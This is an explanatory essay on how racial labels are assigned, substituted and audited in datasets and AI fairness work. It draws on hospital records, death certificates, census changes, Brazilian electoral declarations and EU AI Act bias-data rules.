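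Without racial labels, a programmer cannot check which inputs track race. A programmer who deletes the race column might also try to delete proxies for race, such as postcode, income and arrest record. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a *California Law Review* article, points out that it is far from obvious what counts as such a proxy.

Many European governments refuse to count people by race. The Race Equality Foundation (2026) attributes this partly to a belief in many countries that racial categorisation had made the Holocaust possible, and partly to the view that official counting gives legitimacy to a false idea. The first reason is serious, because a list of people by race could be used to persecute them, whatever its original purpose. But refusing to count also has a drawback. Doh's doctoral thesis on face analysis, *Faces in the Machine*, quotes the public health researchers Braveman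 and Parker Dominguez, who observe that abandoning the word "race" has not led to routine health monitoring of the groups that racism affects.

### Finding segregated groups without racial labels

As a third option, Benthall and Haynes propose having a program find the groups that society keeps apart, then using those groups as the protected attribute A in fairness calculations.

Sociologists often measure segregation between neighbourhoods with the dissimilarity index:

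D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of White and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals for the city. D is 0 when both groups are spread across the city in the same proportions and 1 when they never share a neighbourhood. But to calculate it, somebody must first sort the residents into White and Black, which is the step that Benthall and Haynes want to avoid. Their method starts from traits instead:

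1. Describe each person with a list of yes-or-no traits related to looks, social class and national origin.
2. Add up the traits in each neighbourhood, and scale the totals so that large and small neighbourhoods are comparable.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of traits that varies most between neighbourhoods.
4. Score each person on that combination, and put everyone above a chosen threshold in one group.
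5. Use membership of that group as A.

Suppose a tiny city has four neighbourhoods with ten residents each.

| Neighbourhood | Dark skin | Low income | Parent born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| East | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| South | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| West | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Having a parent born abroad is equally common in every neighbourhood, so it gets a weight of 0. Skin colour differs most between neighbourhoods, so it gets a weight of about 0.8. Income gets about 0.6. A resident with dark skin and a low income therefore scores 1.4, one with dark skin alone scores 0.8, one with a low income alone scores 0.6, and everyone else scores 0.

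Salvador has dark skin, and if his restaurant job pays badly, he scores 1.4. The program would put him in the segregated group without anyone deciding whether he is White, Black or Hispanic. The method could also work in countries where American categories make no sense, and might find a segregated group that has no official name.

A dark-skinned surgeon scores 0.8, so a threshold of 0.7 includes her and a threshold of 1 excludes her, although a prejudiced landlord would treat her the same either way. A threshold of 0.5 would also include light-skinned people on low incomes. The analyst who sets the threshold draws a category boundary, much as a census official does. Someone also has to decide who counts as having "dark skin", so the method replaces one labelling event with several smaller ones.

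A second version uses social ties. The analyst adds together the traits of each pair of connected people, then looks for the combination that varies most between pairs. If friends usually share a trait, most pairs total 2 or 0. If they don't, more pairs total 1, and the totals vary less. Once everyone has a group, the assortativity coefficient measures how separate the groups are:

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

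The first sum is the share of ties that join members of the same group, and the second is the share expected by chance. If 80% of ties fall within groups and chance would give 50%, r is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A value of 1 means no ties cross between groups.

This version could easily miss a small minority. Suppose half the population has brown eyes, which have no effect on friendship, and a tenth belongs to a minority whose members befriend only each other. The pair totals have a variance of 0.5 for brown eyes but only 0.36 for the minority trait, so the first component would mostly reflect eye colour. Rescaling each trait beforehand would fix this example, but the published sketch omits this step.

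Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested either version when they published the idea. They suggest testing it by also collecting ordinary racial labels and checking how well the components match them, so even this method needs racial labels at least once. It also needs a lot of other personal data. Public Books' *Understanding Race with AI*, an essay that restates the proposal, suggests reading facial features from driving licence photographs and taking ancestry from genealogical databases. Many people would probably find that more intrusive than a question about race on a form.

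### Objections from people who would keep race, or drop the system

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree with Benthall and Haynes about the problem but reject their solution. They argue that race is a human invention but people still sort one another by it, so replacing it with "race-like" categories avoids measuring what needs to be measured. The landlord who turns away the surgeon is reacting to her race as he sees it, not to her score on a principal component.

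They also doubt that groups derived from housing patterns would make sense in a study of courts, schools or employment, and they expect people to read the new groups as races anyway. Genetics researchers warn that ancestry results are not race, but customers of genetic testing companies still interpret them as race.

The objection about sidestepping race is convincing when the worry is prejudice, but weaker when the harm comes from where people live. A city that wants to know whether its bus-routing model underserves segregated districts might learn more from Benthall and Haynes's groups than from a race column. Hanna and colleagues themselves credit the method with fitting its measure to a particular inequality.

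They recommend that researchers keep measuring race but treat it as having several dimensions, and choose the one that matters in the setting under study. They also want researchers to study the processes that produce racial inequality and consider the views of the people most affected. This is sensible advice, but it leaves developers to work out which dimension to choose. Five years later, Were, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Role and use of race in artificial intelligence and machine learning models* that researchers and developers in health care still had no clear framework for handling race.

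In a 2019 response to Benthall and Haynes, which Hanna and colleagues quote, J. Khadijah Abdurahman argues that research on algorithmic fairness avoids the larger problem. Researchers should not only contest how an algorithm's protected classes come about but also reject "the notion human beings should be placed in cages in the first place". On this view, a fairer COMPAS would still help to imprison people.

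Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* makes a similar point about scores that help decide who stays in jail before trial. Holding people because of statistical correlations itself departs from legal norms, yet most of the debate has focused on whether the scores are biased. Collecting racial data could make a bad system look repairable. But opponents of a system can use racial labels too, and ProPublica's audit gave critics of COMPAS some of their best-known evidence. Abdurahman's argument is a good reason to ask whether a system should exist before asking what labels it needs, but it does not show that labels are useless once a system is running.

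### Dropping racial categories

Hanna and colleagues would refine the measurement of race, but *Position*, a 2025 paper by Doh, Höltgen and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML, argues against relying on fixed racial categories at all. It objects that the usual categories come from the United States, fit badly elsewhere and erase people of mixed race.

Doh's thesis illustrates the last complaint with two image generators, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. When prompted for 30 pictures each of "a mixed-race person", both kept producing people with medium-brown skin and curly or afro-textured hair. On a scale where 1 means identical, the generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.87 for Stable Diffusion and 0.83 for Midjourney, compared with 0.79 for photographs of real mixed-race people. The samples are small, but they suggest that the generators show mixed-race people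 as more alike than they are. The results are weaker evidence for abandoning labels, because Doh needed photographs labelled "mixed race" to make the comparison.

Doh and colleagues would record, instead of race, the features that lead people in a particular place to treat someone as a member of a racial group. They call these "constitutive features", a term from earlier work by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. The features might include skin tone, facial features, language and nationality. The people affected would help choose them and have real power over the decision. In much of Europe, for instance, a system would have to cover discrimination against Roma people, which the standard American categories would miss.

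The thesis describes two ways to use such features without a single race column. One is Rose's "race function", which estimates how observers would perceive each combination of traits. Someone who looks and sounds like Salvador might come out as 60% Black, 30% Hispanic and 10% White. This captures disagreement that a single label would hide, but estimating the percentages still requires asking observers about race.

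The other is multicalibration. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 20% risk of missing a payment, about 20% do miss one. Multicalibration requires this to hold within many overlapping groups, such as Portuguese speakers, people with dark skin, and dark-skinned Portuguese speakers. Nobody has to name a race, but the smaller groups may contain too few people to test. Doh also notes that the method does not easily account for the social context that makes some groups matter more than others.

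Doh and colleagues accept that racial categories are sometimes necessary. Civil rights groups may need a shared category to make a political case, and American law protects people from unequal outcomes by race in employment and some other areas. In practice, Doh and colleagues therefore disagree with Hanna and colleagues mostly about the default. Hanna's group would measure race with care, while Doh's would expect a developer to justify using racial categories at all.

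### What the substitutes can detect

Skin tone is the most common substitute for race in computer vision. It suits tests of cameras and face detectors, which can fail on dark skin whatever a person's race. But observers react to more than skin tone, and skin tone is hard to judge independently of race. Psychologists have found that people see an average Black face as darker than an average White face even when the two images are equally bright. When Doh showed the pair to two AI models, Gemini 2.0 reproduced the illusion in all ten trials and ChatGPT-4o in eight. A skin tone label from a human or machine rater may therefore contain a judgement about race, which is a reason to measure colour with an instrument where possible.

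Yucer and colleagues, whose work Doh describes, annotated face datasets for six visible traits (skin tone, eyelid type, nose shape, lip shape, hair colour and hair texture). They found that face recognition models were biased against faces with darker skin, wider noses or monolid eyes, and that the effects compounded when traits occurred together. An engineer can learn more about what to fix from these results than from a gap between "Black" and "White".

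When auditors have only names and addresses, they can estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods using a method called BISG. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, notes that researchers can quantify the errors in these estimates. That makes the method more useful for comparing large groups than for deciding any one person's race.

Auditors can also measure discrimination directly, without knowing anyone's race. In a paired test, an auditor submits two otherwise identical job applications, one under a name that employers associate with Black applicants and one under a name they associate with White applicants. If the results differ consistently, the names caused the difference. But Wang points out that first names usually signal gender as well, so nobody can test a "Black name" in general. Researchers have built similar tests for face analysis by altering one feature of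 a picture at a time.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | Equipment or software that fails on dark skin | Bias triggered by other features, names or accents |
| Several facial traits | Which visible features go with errors | Bias that does not depend on looks |
| Ancestry | Whether people with origins in different regions are present | How strangers treat a person |
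| Estimate from name and address | Gaps between groups in large files | Any individual's race, and bias based on looks |
| Language and nationality | Bias against migrants and minority-language speakers | Bias against citizens who speak the majority language |
| Segregation-based groups | Gaps between groups that live or socialise apart | Prejudice against members of a group who live among others |
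| Paired tests | Whether a racial cue changes a decision | Gaps caused by unequal schooling, wealth or past treatment |

Paired tests give the clearest evidence of cause, but they cannot replace group comparisons, because some disparities appear only when real applicants are compared. For example, a lender could treat both applicants in every matched pair identically and still reject far more Black applicants because its model relies on inherited wealth.

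### Matching the label to the purpose

Wang argues that the kind of discrimination under study should determine how an auditor measures race. Combined with the arguments above, this suggests a procedure for anyone planning a dataset:

1. Decide whether the system should exist. If its basic purpose is unjust, equal error rates will not help.
2. Write down, in one sentence, the claim that the labels are meant to support.
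3. Look for a more direct measure, such as a blood test, a light meter or a paired test. If one answers the question, do not collect racial labels.
4. If labels are still necessary, choose the kind that fits the way the harm happens.
5. Choose the categories with people from the groups concerned.
6. Label the fewest people that will give a reliable answer, and set a date for deleting the labels.

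Observed race is the right label when people might discriminate based on the race they perceive. The labels should come from observers who have the same cues as the decision-makers. If a manager saw only a written application, the useful label is the race that the name and address suggest. Paying people to label a large dataset is expensive, but Andrus and Villeneuve note that it can work well for a small test set when discrimination is likely to follow perceived race. Self-reported race would be a poor substitute because it often differs from the race that strangers perceive.

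Self-identification is the better choice for measuring representation. A university that wants to know whether Native American students are missing from its survey should ask the students, using categories that match the population figures it will use for comparison. However, SIPS's *When race categories do not reflect racial identities* (2025), a conference talk about four studies with 572 participants, reports that many people felt the traditional categories did not represent them. Adding an open question would let people describe themselves in their own words, and the university could still use the tick boxes for its comparison.

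For biological risk, neither label is appropriate if doctors can measure the relevant trait directly. They can use cystatin C to assess kidney function, and for a genetic disease, a test for the variant is more informative than a racial label. Malinowska and Serpico (2023), in *Epistemological Pitfalls in the Proxy Theory of Race*, argue that genomics researchers should no longer have to use official American racial categories, because the categories are too imprecise. The choice is harder when no direct measure exists, because a racial label may improve predictions on average, as it did in the old kidney formula, while making them worse for some individuals. Even when a direct test exists, a hospital may need racial labels to check whether Black patients get the test as often as others, since that is a question about access to care.

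### An example: scoring video interviews

Suppose an American employer records interviews with 2,000 applicants a year. Recruiters watch and score the recordings, and the employer plans to train a model on the scores to rank future applicants. Assume it has decided, after some debate, that ranking people this way is justified. The employer has three concerns.

The first is that the video software may lose track of dark-skinned faces in poor light. The employer can test this without racial labels by measuring skin colour and lighting and counting failures.

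The second is that recruiters may have given lower scores to people who look Black. A paired test, with actors reading the same script, could show whether looks affect the recruiters' scores, but not how far bias has affected the scores already in the training data. To measure that, the employer needs observed race. It could draw 400 recordings at random and ask three people to label each one. They would watch the same footage as the recruiters but not see the scores.

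The third concern is that few Hispanic people apply. This concern is about representation, so the employer adds a voluntary question to the application form and compares the answers with local census figures.

If Salvador applies, the observers may label him Black while he ticks Hispanic on the form. The employer should keep the two labels in separate columns, because it collected them to answer different questions.

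### The risks of holding racial labels

Anyone who obtains the employer's file could use it to discriminate. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that racial data can expose people to the treatment an audit is supposed to detect, and that algorithmic discrimination is hard to prove in individual cases. Techniques for auditing a model while keeping the data private were still experimental in 2022. Recording who assigned each label adds more personal information to protect.

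Consent depends on the type of label. People who tick a box for their race know that the employer has the information, though they may not know how it will be used later. The applicants in the 400 recordings might never learn that strangers had judged their race. Andrus and Villeneuve expect a public backlash when people discover such labelling, as happened with Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories. But relying on self-identification alone leaves gaps, because many people will not share sensitive information unless they trust the reason for collecting it.

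Substitutes for race, such as the detailed facial features recorded in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, carry the same dangers. IBM withdrew the dataset after it emerged that the photographs had come from the web without the subjects' explicit consent.

Companies also have a selfish reason to avoid racial labels. Partnership on AI explains that a firm that finds discrimination without a plan to correct it may face legal liability, so an employer should decide what it will do about a gap before it starts looking for one. Andrus and Villeneuve are also concerned that companies that hold the data and run the tests have the power to define what counts as bias.

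In the United States, using race in a decision is legally riskier than using some other attributes. Wang explains that courts apply "strict scrutiny" when the government classifies people by race, even to reverse past discrimination. The government must have a compelling interest and use a method narrowly tailored to it. The test for gender is less demanding. For private companies, the rules vary by industry. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, the law in many areas forbids asking people for sensitive details but not using those details to test for discrimination. This pushes auditors towards guessing race, which is less accurate and gives people no say.

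### European Union rules in late 2026

EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only under strict conditions. The original AI Act made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers (broadly, developers) of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended the exception to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers (organisations that use AI systems). The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

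The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now contains the exception. It allows the use of special category data only where strictly necessary, and all of these conditions must hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation.
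- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

For the newly included organisations, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

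If the employer ran its interview system in Belgium, it would have to consider the paired test with actors before labelling anyone's race, because synthetic data might be enough. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the employer from sending labelled recordings to an outside auditor. It would have to delete the labels once it had corrected a bias, so it might need to collect new ones to check whether the bias had returned. The employer could not rely on the exception to answer its question about who applies, because the exception covers only detecting and correcting bias.

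The wider permission does not require anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have duties to examine their data for bias, but the amendments postponed them. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported that, during the negotiations, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to keep the exception narrow and strictly necessary. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a separate proposal to amend the General Data Protection Regulation, which contains the underlying rules on special category data, was still before EU lawmakers in July 2026.

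## How labels change with the assigner, the date and the setting

Unlike the employer in the video interview example, most dataset builders can't choose who assigns the labels or what those people see, because they reuse labels that a hospital, a registry or an election office collected for its own reasons. To find out how much those circumstances matter, researchers compare two labels for the same person. In the United States, the two usually match for people recorded as Black or White, but much less often for American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people of several races.

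### Hospital records and patients' own answers

At many American hospitals, a registration clerk enters each patient's race. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* describes the process at a teaching hospital in central New York, where the clerk has to remember to ask and feel comfortable doing so, and the patient has to be willing and able to answer. Otherwise, the clerk can leave the field blank or guess. In *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025) cite research in which clerks inferred a patient's race from surname or appearance, and a survey in which 28% of respondents were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race.

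Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges With Quality of Race and Ethnicity Data in Observational Databases*, found that race or ethnicity was unknown for 57% of 2.4 million patients at one New York City health system and for 25% of 160 million patients in two national collections. They then compared hospital records with paper surveys that patients had filled in themselves, treating the patients' answers as the gold standard. Of the patients who recorded their own race and ethnicity, 86% gave clinically useful information, and 66% gave information that differed from the hospital's record.

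The 66% figure does not separate blank records from wrong ones. Tsalidis and colleagues restate it as the share of patients who "selected different categories than their EHR" (electronic health record). That wording suggests that two-thirds of patients contradicted a recorded label, but the share who did so is probably smaller. Suppose that 57 of 100 surveyed patients had no race on file, the same proportion as in the health system as a whole.

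- If every blank counts as discrepant, blanks make up 57 of the 66 discrepancies. Only 9 of the 43 patients with a label, or 21%, contradicted it.
- If a blank counts only when the patient gave a useful answer, blanks make up about 49 of the 66, and 17 of the 43 (40%) contradicted their label.
- If blanks do not count at all, 66% of the patients with a label contradicted it.

These figures are rough, because the surveyed patients may have had fewer blanks than other patients. Tsalidis and colleagues also describe a smaller survey at two other New York clinics, where 33% of respondents at one and 22% at the other identified differently from the clinic's registration database. Either of the first two readings fits that survey better, so a contradiction rate somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths is more believable than two-thirds. The difference between a blank and a wrong label matters to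 anyone auditing a model with these records, because a patient with a blank drops out of the audit, while a patient with a wrong label is counted in the wrong group.

Errors are also more common for some racial categories than others. Another study cited by Tsalidis and colleagues looked at patients admitted to two different hospitals. White and Black patients usually had the same label at both, but agreement was very low for every other category. Because the patients were the same, the differences must have come from the staff, the forms or the answers given on the day.

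Forms can cause mismatches even when everyone is careful. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* compared a children's emergency department's records with parents' answers to a questionnaire. Many mismatches arose because the software required both a race and an ethnicity, even if a parent considered "Hispanic" a complete answer. The software also let staff choose several categories, but they did not do so. The parents' answers were also a substitute, since nobody had asked the children.

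Tsalidis and colleagues encountered the same problem while working on CHoRUS, a project that is pooling the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients for AI research. Some hospitals in the project offer over 100 ethnic subcategories. Some give patients of mixed descent a "multiracial" option, and others let them tick every box that applies. A patient with a Black and a White parent would enter the pooled data as "multiracial" from one hospital and as "Black" and "White" from another.

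### Death certificates

In the United States, a funeral director or a clinician records race on a death certificate, because the person who died cannot report it. *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity* describes their criteria as largely unknown. They may go by skin colour, hair, clothing, tattoos or a conversation with the family. Funeral directors in North Carolina suggested in informal discussions that they record someone as American Indian only if they see an obvious sign of tribal membership. Someone with a Spanish-sounding surname may be recorded as Hispanic and White instead.

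The best test of the race labels on death certificates compares them with survey responses from when the same people were alive. In 2016, Arias, Heron and Hakes made this comparison for the National Center for Health Statistics, using death certificates from 1999 to 2011 and earlier entries in the Current Population Survey, a government household survey. About 40% of people recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native in the survey had a different race on their death certificate. The figure was about 3% for Hispanic people and for Asians and Pacific Islanders. The survey entries were not all self-identification, because one member of a household can answer for the rest.

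A second comparison, *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates*, by Saperstein, Penner and Andrew Noymer, seems to give a much lower error rate. In a 1993 survey, the next of kin of people who had died disagreed with the race on the death certificate in 1.1% of cases overall, and in 8.8% of cases where the certificate said American Indian.

The two results measure different things. Suppose a region has 20,000 death certificates, of which 100 say American Indian and 19,900 say White. If relatives dispute 9 of the 100, the error rate among certificates marked American Indian is 9%. If 60 of the White certificates are for American Indians, that is only 0.3% of them, so the White label looks almost perfect. But the region then had 151 American Indian deaths (91 + 60), and officials recorded 60 of them, or about 40%, as White. Officials can therefore misclassify a large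 share of a small group as members of a much larger one while the error rate for the larger group's label stays low.

These errors distort published death rates because funeral directors record the race of the dead, while population counts come from census forms that people fill in themselves. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 American Indians die in a year, but 400 of their death certificates give another race. The published rate would be 600 per 100,000 instead of 1,000. If the White rate is 800, the American Indian rate would appear to be 25% lower when it is actually 25% higher.

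The numbers are invented, but the reversal happens in real data. *Colorectal Cancer Incidence and Mortality Disparities in New Mexico* notes that, nationally, American Indians appear to have lower mortality than White people, but have higher mortality once researchers correct for misclassification. In North Dakota, the published mortality rates for American Indians are already far above those for White people, and *Premature mortality patterns among American Indians in North Dakota, 2010–2019 (pre-pandemic)* says the same correction would raise them further.

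Misclassification also varies by place of death. In New Mexico, linking death records to Indian Health Service files showed a misclassification rate under 4%, about a tenth of the national figure. Nearly all of the state's American Indians live in counties where the Service's records of race are most accurate. A single national correction factor would therefore make New Mexico's figures less accurate. To correct a particular file, an analyst needs to know where each certificate came from and what kind of official filled it in.

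### People who change their answers

Some people report a different race when asked again, but comparisons between a clerk's label and a patient's own answer assume that the patient's answer stays the same. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, a review, describes an analysis that linked individuals' answers in the 2000 and 2010 US censuses. About 9.8 million people, or 6.1% of those it linked, gave a different race in 2010.

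Changes were most common among minorities and people of mixed descent. Of those who reported several races in the 2000 census, only 40% did so again in a follow-up survey. Among minority respondents generally, between 55% and 78% gave consistent answers. In a 1974 comparison, a third of people had a different racial or ethnic status one year after their first interview. Few of them can have changed how they saw themselves within a year, so much of that change probably came from how they understood or answered the question.

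Published census totals can hide most changes in people's racial labels. If 10,000 people switch from White to American Indian and 9,000 switch the other way, the American Indian total rises by only 1,000, even though 19,000 people have changed their label.

Some label changes reflect events in a person's life. *Diversity-in-a-dish*, a 2026 paper on stem cell research, mentions people of mixed descent who settle on a single race in adulthood, perhaps after marrying or leaving their childhood home. The assigner may also have changed, since a parent usually fills in a child's census form and the child takes over later. Even in a household with two adults, a different one may fill in the form ten years later. So when a person's label differs between linked census records, their view of their own race may not have changed.

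Racial labels in a dataset need dates even when everyone identified their own race, because some people's answers change over time. Joining self-reports from 2000 to hospital records from 2010 would produce some mismatches even if the hospital had recorded every patient's answer correctly.

### The dispute over imprisonment and race

Saperstein and Penner's 2012 study linked changes in recorded race to changes in social status. It used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began following 12,686 young Americans in 1979. Interviewers recorded each respondent's race as Black, White or other at the end of most interviews until 1998, and respondents also reported their own race or origins twice, more than twenty years apart. The race that interviewers recorded changed at least once for about 20% of respondents. People were less likely to be recorded as White, and less likely to call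 themselves White, after they had been in prison, lost a job or fallen into poverty.

Kramer and colleagues replied in 2016 that much of this was measurement error, and Alba and colleagues published a separate critique. *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States* summarises the objections. Some interviewers may have had little experience of ethnic diversity and classified people unreliably. The analysis also left out survey weights, which correct for the survey having deliberately oversampled some groups. The critics concluded that racial fluidity was less common than Saperstein and Penner had claimed.

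Random error can explain a link with prison, even though an interviewer's mistake has nothing to do with a respondent's criminal record. Suppose interviewers classify 100,000 people whom practically everyone sees as White and 100,000 whom practically everyone sees as Black, and tick the wrong box 2% of the time. In the first year they record 98,000 of the first group as White, along with 2,000 of the second group by mistake.

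Suppose that over the next year 2% of the first group and 10% of the second go to prison. Among the people recorded as White, 1,960 from the first group and 200 from the second are imprisoned. At the next interview, interviewers record 39 of the 1,960 as Black by mistake and 196 of the 200 as Black correctly. In total, the recorded race of 235 of the 2,160 prisoners (11%) changes from White to Black. Among people who stayed out of prison, the same calculation gives 3,685 out of 97,840, or 4%. Imprisonment appears to almost triple the chance of a change in race, although in this example it has no effect on how anyone perceives another person's race.

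Several kinds of evidence could show whether the real data contain more than this:

- **A longer run of labels.** A slip usually appears as one odd entry in a consistent series, such as Black, Black, White, Black, Black. A lasting change appears as a run of White followed by a run of Black that begins after the prison sentence.
- **Two observers at the same interview.** If each writes down a race without seeing the other's answer, their disagreement measures the error rate directly. If they disagree more about former prisoners, the error is not random.
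- **An experiment.** Researchers can show different people the same face and change only the signs of status.

In a 2011 experiment, Freeman, Penner, Saperstein and colleagues blended Black and White faces by computer and dressed them in high-status or low-status clothes, such as a business suit or a janitor's uniform. Viewers were more likely to call a face Black when it appeared with low-status clothes, especially if the face was racially ambiguous. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* found that officials were more likely to record homicide victims as Black and people who had died of cirrhosis as American Indian, even after accounting for how the next of kin identified them.

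These studies make it likely that signs of status influence some observers. However, they come partly from the same team, and they do not settle the critics' dispute over how large the effect was in the national survey. A change in who assigns the label could also explain part of the pattern. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* describes how prisons classify new inmates from a list of categories that differs between facilities. Inmates have some say, but officials make the final choice when the two disagree. A file that combined survey answers with prison records would therefore show people changing race on entering prison only because a different person had assigned the label.

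The two sides also disagree about what counts as an error. An interviewer who writes "Black" because the respondent is wearing a prison uniform has made a mistake if the race column is meant to measure ancestry. If the column is meant to measure observed race, the label is accurate, and the uniform partly explains why the interviewer saw the respondent as Black. The first two tests require knowing who conducted each interview, when and where, so an analyst cannot apply either to a column that holds only the latest label.

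### Brazilian candidates and their declared race

The setting of a labelling event includes where it happens, who else is present and what depends on the answer. It can affect the answer even when little is at stake. *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States* cites a study in which 12% of American adolescents reported a different race at home than at school. The stakes are higher in Brazilian elections, where candidates report their race publicly and money depends on the answer.

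Since 2014, Brazil has required every electoral candidate to declare their "colour or race" as white, black (*preto*), brown (*pardo*), yellow or Indigenous. Brazilian categories are based mainly on appearance, so two siblings can correctly give different answers. *Pardo*, which can also mean mixed-race, is the largest category in the population.

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) uses these declarations, taken from the electoral court's records, as race labels for testing face recognition. The benchmark matches 547,519 faces from public videos of 5,103 elected politicians against a gallery of 70,861 official candidate portraits. The paper argues that using declarations greatly reduces the noise from annotators or programs guessing a person's race, and that the labels include the *pardo* category, which American and European benchmarks lack.

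The program Diano and colleagues tested identified nearly everyone in clear images. In the worst images, where its first guess was right only 19% of the time, it did best on white politicians, somewhat worse on black and *pardo* politicians, and worse still on yellow and Indigenous ones. To interpret those gaps, a reader has to know what the labels mean. Diano and colleagues warn that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what politicians declare, and they advise users to treat the labels as administrative self-declarations.

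Statisticians at Brazil's electoral court used taxpayer numbers to match people who stood in both the 2016 and 2020 local elections (Eirado, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025, *Análise da distribuição de candidaturas, vagas de eleitos e recursos de financiamento*). Of the 173,437 repeat candidates, 44,866 (26%) had a different racial category in 2020. The table shows the three largest groups. The remaining candidates in each row chose yellow or Indigenous in 2020, or had no race on file.

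| Declared in 2016 | Candidates | White in 2020 | *Pardo* in 2020 | *Preto* in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89,098 | 70,243 (79%) | 17,012 (19%) | 872 (1%) |
| *Pardo* | 68,319 | 14,309 (21%) | 46,756 (68%) | 5,951 (9%) |
| *Preto* | 14,655 | 604 (4%) | 4,603 (31%) | 9,242 (63%) |

Of the 6,408 candidates who ran in both the 2018 and 2022 general elections, 1,335 (21%) changed racial category. The true figure was slightly higher, because the count left out anyone who had filed two registrations with different races in the same election.

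Campaign funding may have influenced some of the changes, but it probably does not explain most of them. In 2020 the electoral court began to require parties to share public campaign funds and broadcasting time with black and *pardo* candidates in proportion to their numbers. From 2022, votes for those candidates also counted double when the state divided its funding between parties. If funding had caused most of the changes, they should have been mainly from white to *pardo* or *preto*. But while 20% of the white candidates made that change in 2020, 18% of the *pardo* and *preto* candidates moved to white. To find out how many people the 2020 rule influenced, researchers would need the same table for a pair of elections before 2020.

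CNN (2021) asked candidates why their race had changed, and their answers varied widely. One had switched from white to black out of solidarity after a series of racist crimes. Another had switched to white on becoming a conservative, having decided that *parda* sounded neutral. CNN also found about 360 candidates who had declared themselves white in two or three elections and then switched to black or brown in 2020, when the funding rule took effect. We would expect this pattern from people seeking funds, but the solidarity candidate also fits it, and he said he had received no money.

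Several candidates said that other people had chosen their racial label. A senator who was recorded as white in three elections and brown in a fourth said different people had filled in his forms. In Goiás, a candidate told O Popular that someone had completed the paperwork without consulting him, and that he was white. Diário do Nordeste's *Sete deputados estaduais e dois federais mudam declaração de cor ou raça* (2026) reports that Emília Pessoa, a state deputy in Ceará, was recorded as white in 2016 and 2018, *parda* in 2020, white in 2022, *parda* in 2024 and white again in 2026. She said that her staff answered the form and that she had never known about the earlier changes.

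In 2026, 58 candidates in Ceará, almost 10% of the state's total, declared a different race from the one they had declared in 2022 or 2024. Portal AZ's *De 2022 para 2026, 786 candidatos mudam declaração de raça ao TSE* (2026) gives a national figure of 4.5%, based on partial data from August. Its base includes first-time candidates, who had no earlier label to change, so this figure doesn't show that declarations have become more stable since 2020.

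The incentives in 2026 were also different. NovoEste's *Candidaturas negras avançam e se aproximam de perfil racial do país* (2026) reports that a 2024 constitutional amendment replaced the proportional rule with a fixed 30% of funds for black and *pardo* candidates. White candidates moved to *pardo* at almost the same rate on the right (11.2%), in the centre (11.6%) and on the left (11.7%), so ideology does not seem to explain much. Public scrutiny had also grown, which discouraged candidates from declaring themselves *pardo*. Terra's *Após polêmica por se autodeclarar pardo, ACM Neto muda autodeclaração racial* (2026) reports that a leading candidate for governor of Bahia changed his declaration from *pardo* to white after the original caused controversy. In Paraíba, the electoral authorities asked three candidates to explain their changes, according to PB Agora's *Três candidatos da PB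 mudam autodeclaração de cor, são notificados* (2026).

In September 2026, researchers classified as white 1,331 candidates for the lower house of Brazil's Congress who had declared themselves black or *pardo*, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Um em cada três candidatos à Câmara se declara preto ou pardo* (2026). The candidates may have been sincere, since someone can identify as *pardo* and look white to a researcher. A face recognition audit could therefore find different gaps between racial groups depending on whether it used declared or observed race.

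UFPR-PEs therefore avoids annotators' guesses, but its labels still depend on the election year, the funding rules and who filled in the form. Rebuilding it with declarations from a different election would change the racial labels of many faces in the same videos.

### When self-identification still deserves preference

Self-identification is a form of labelling, and its result depends on the options listed, the date and what the person stands to gain. *Racial re-inscriptions?*, a 2025 paper on German surveys, adds that a fixed list makes identity look more static than it is, so self-reports can reify race just as labels assigned by a clerk can. Polubriaginof and colleagues call self-reports a gold standard, which is reasonable for checking a clerk's labels but claims too much if it implies that the answers do not depend on context.

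Self-identification is still a good starting point. Clerks and funeral directors make most of their mistakes about small groups, and an analyst who relies on their labels could miss 40% of the American Indians in a file. Population figures come mostly from people's own answers, so rates that use them as the denominator make sense only if the numerator is self-reported too. People also know things about their family and upbringing that observers can't see.

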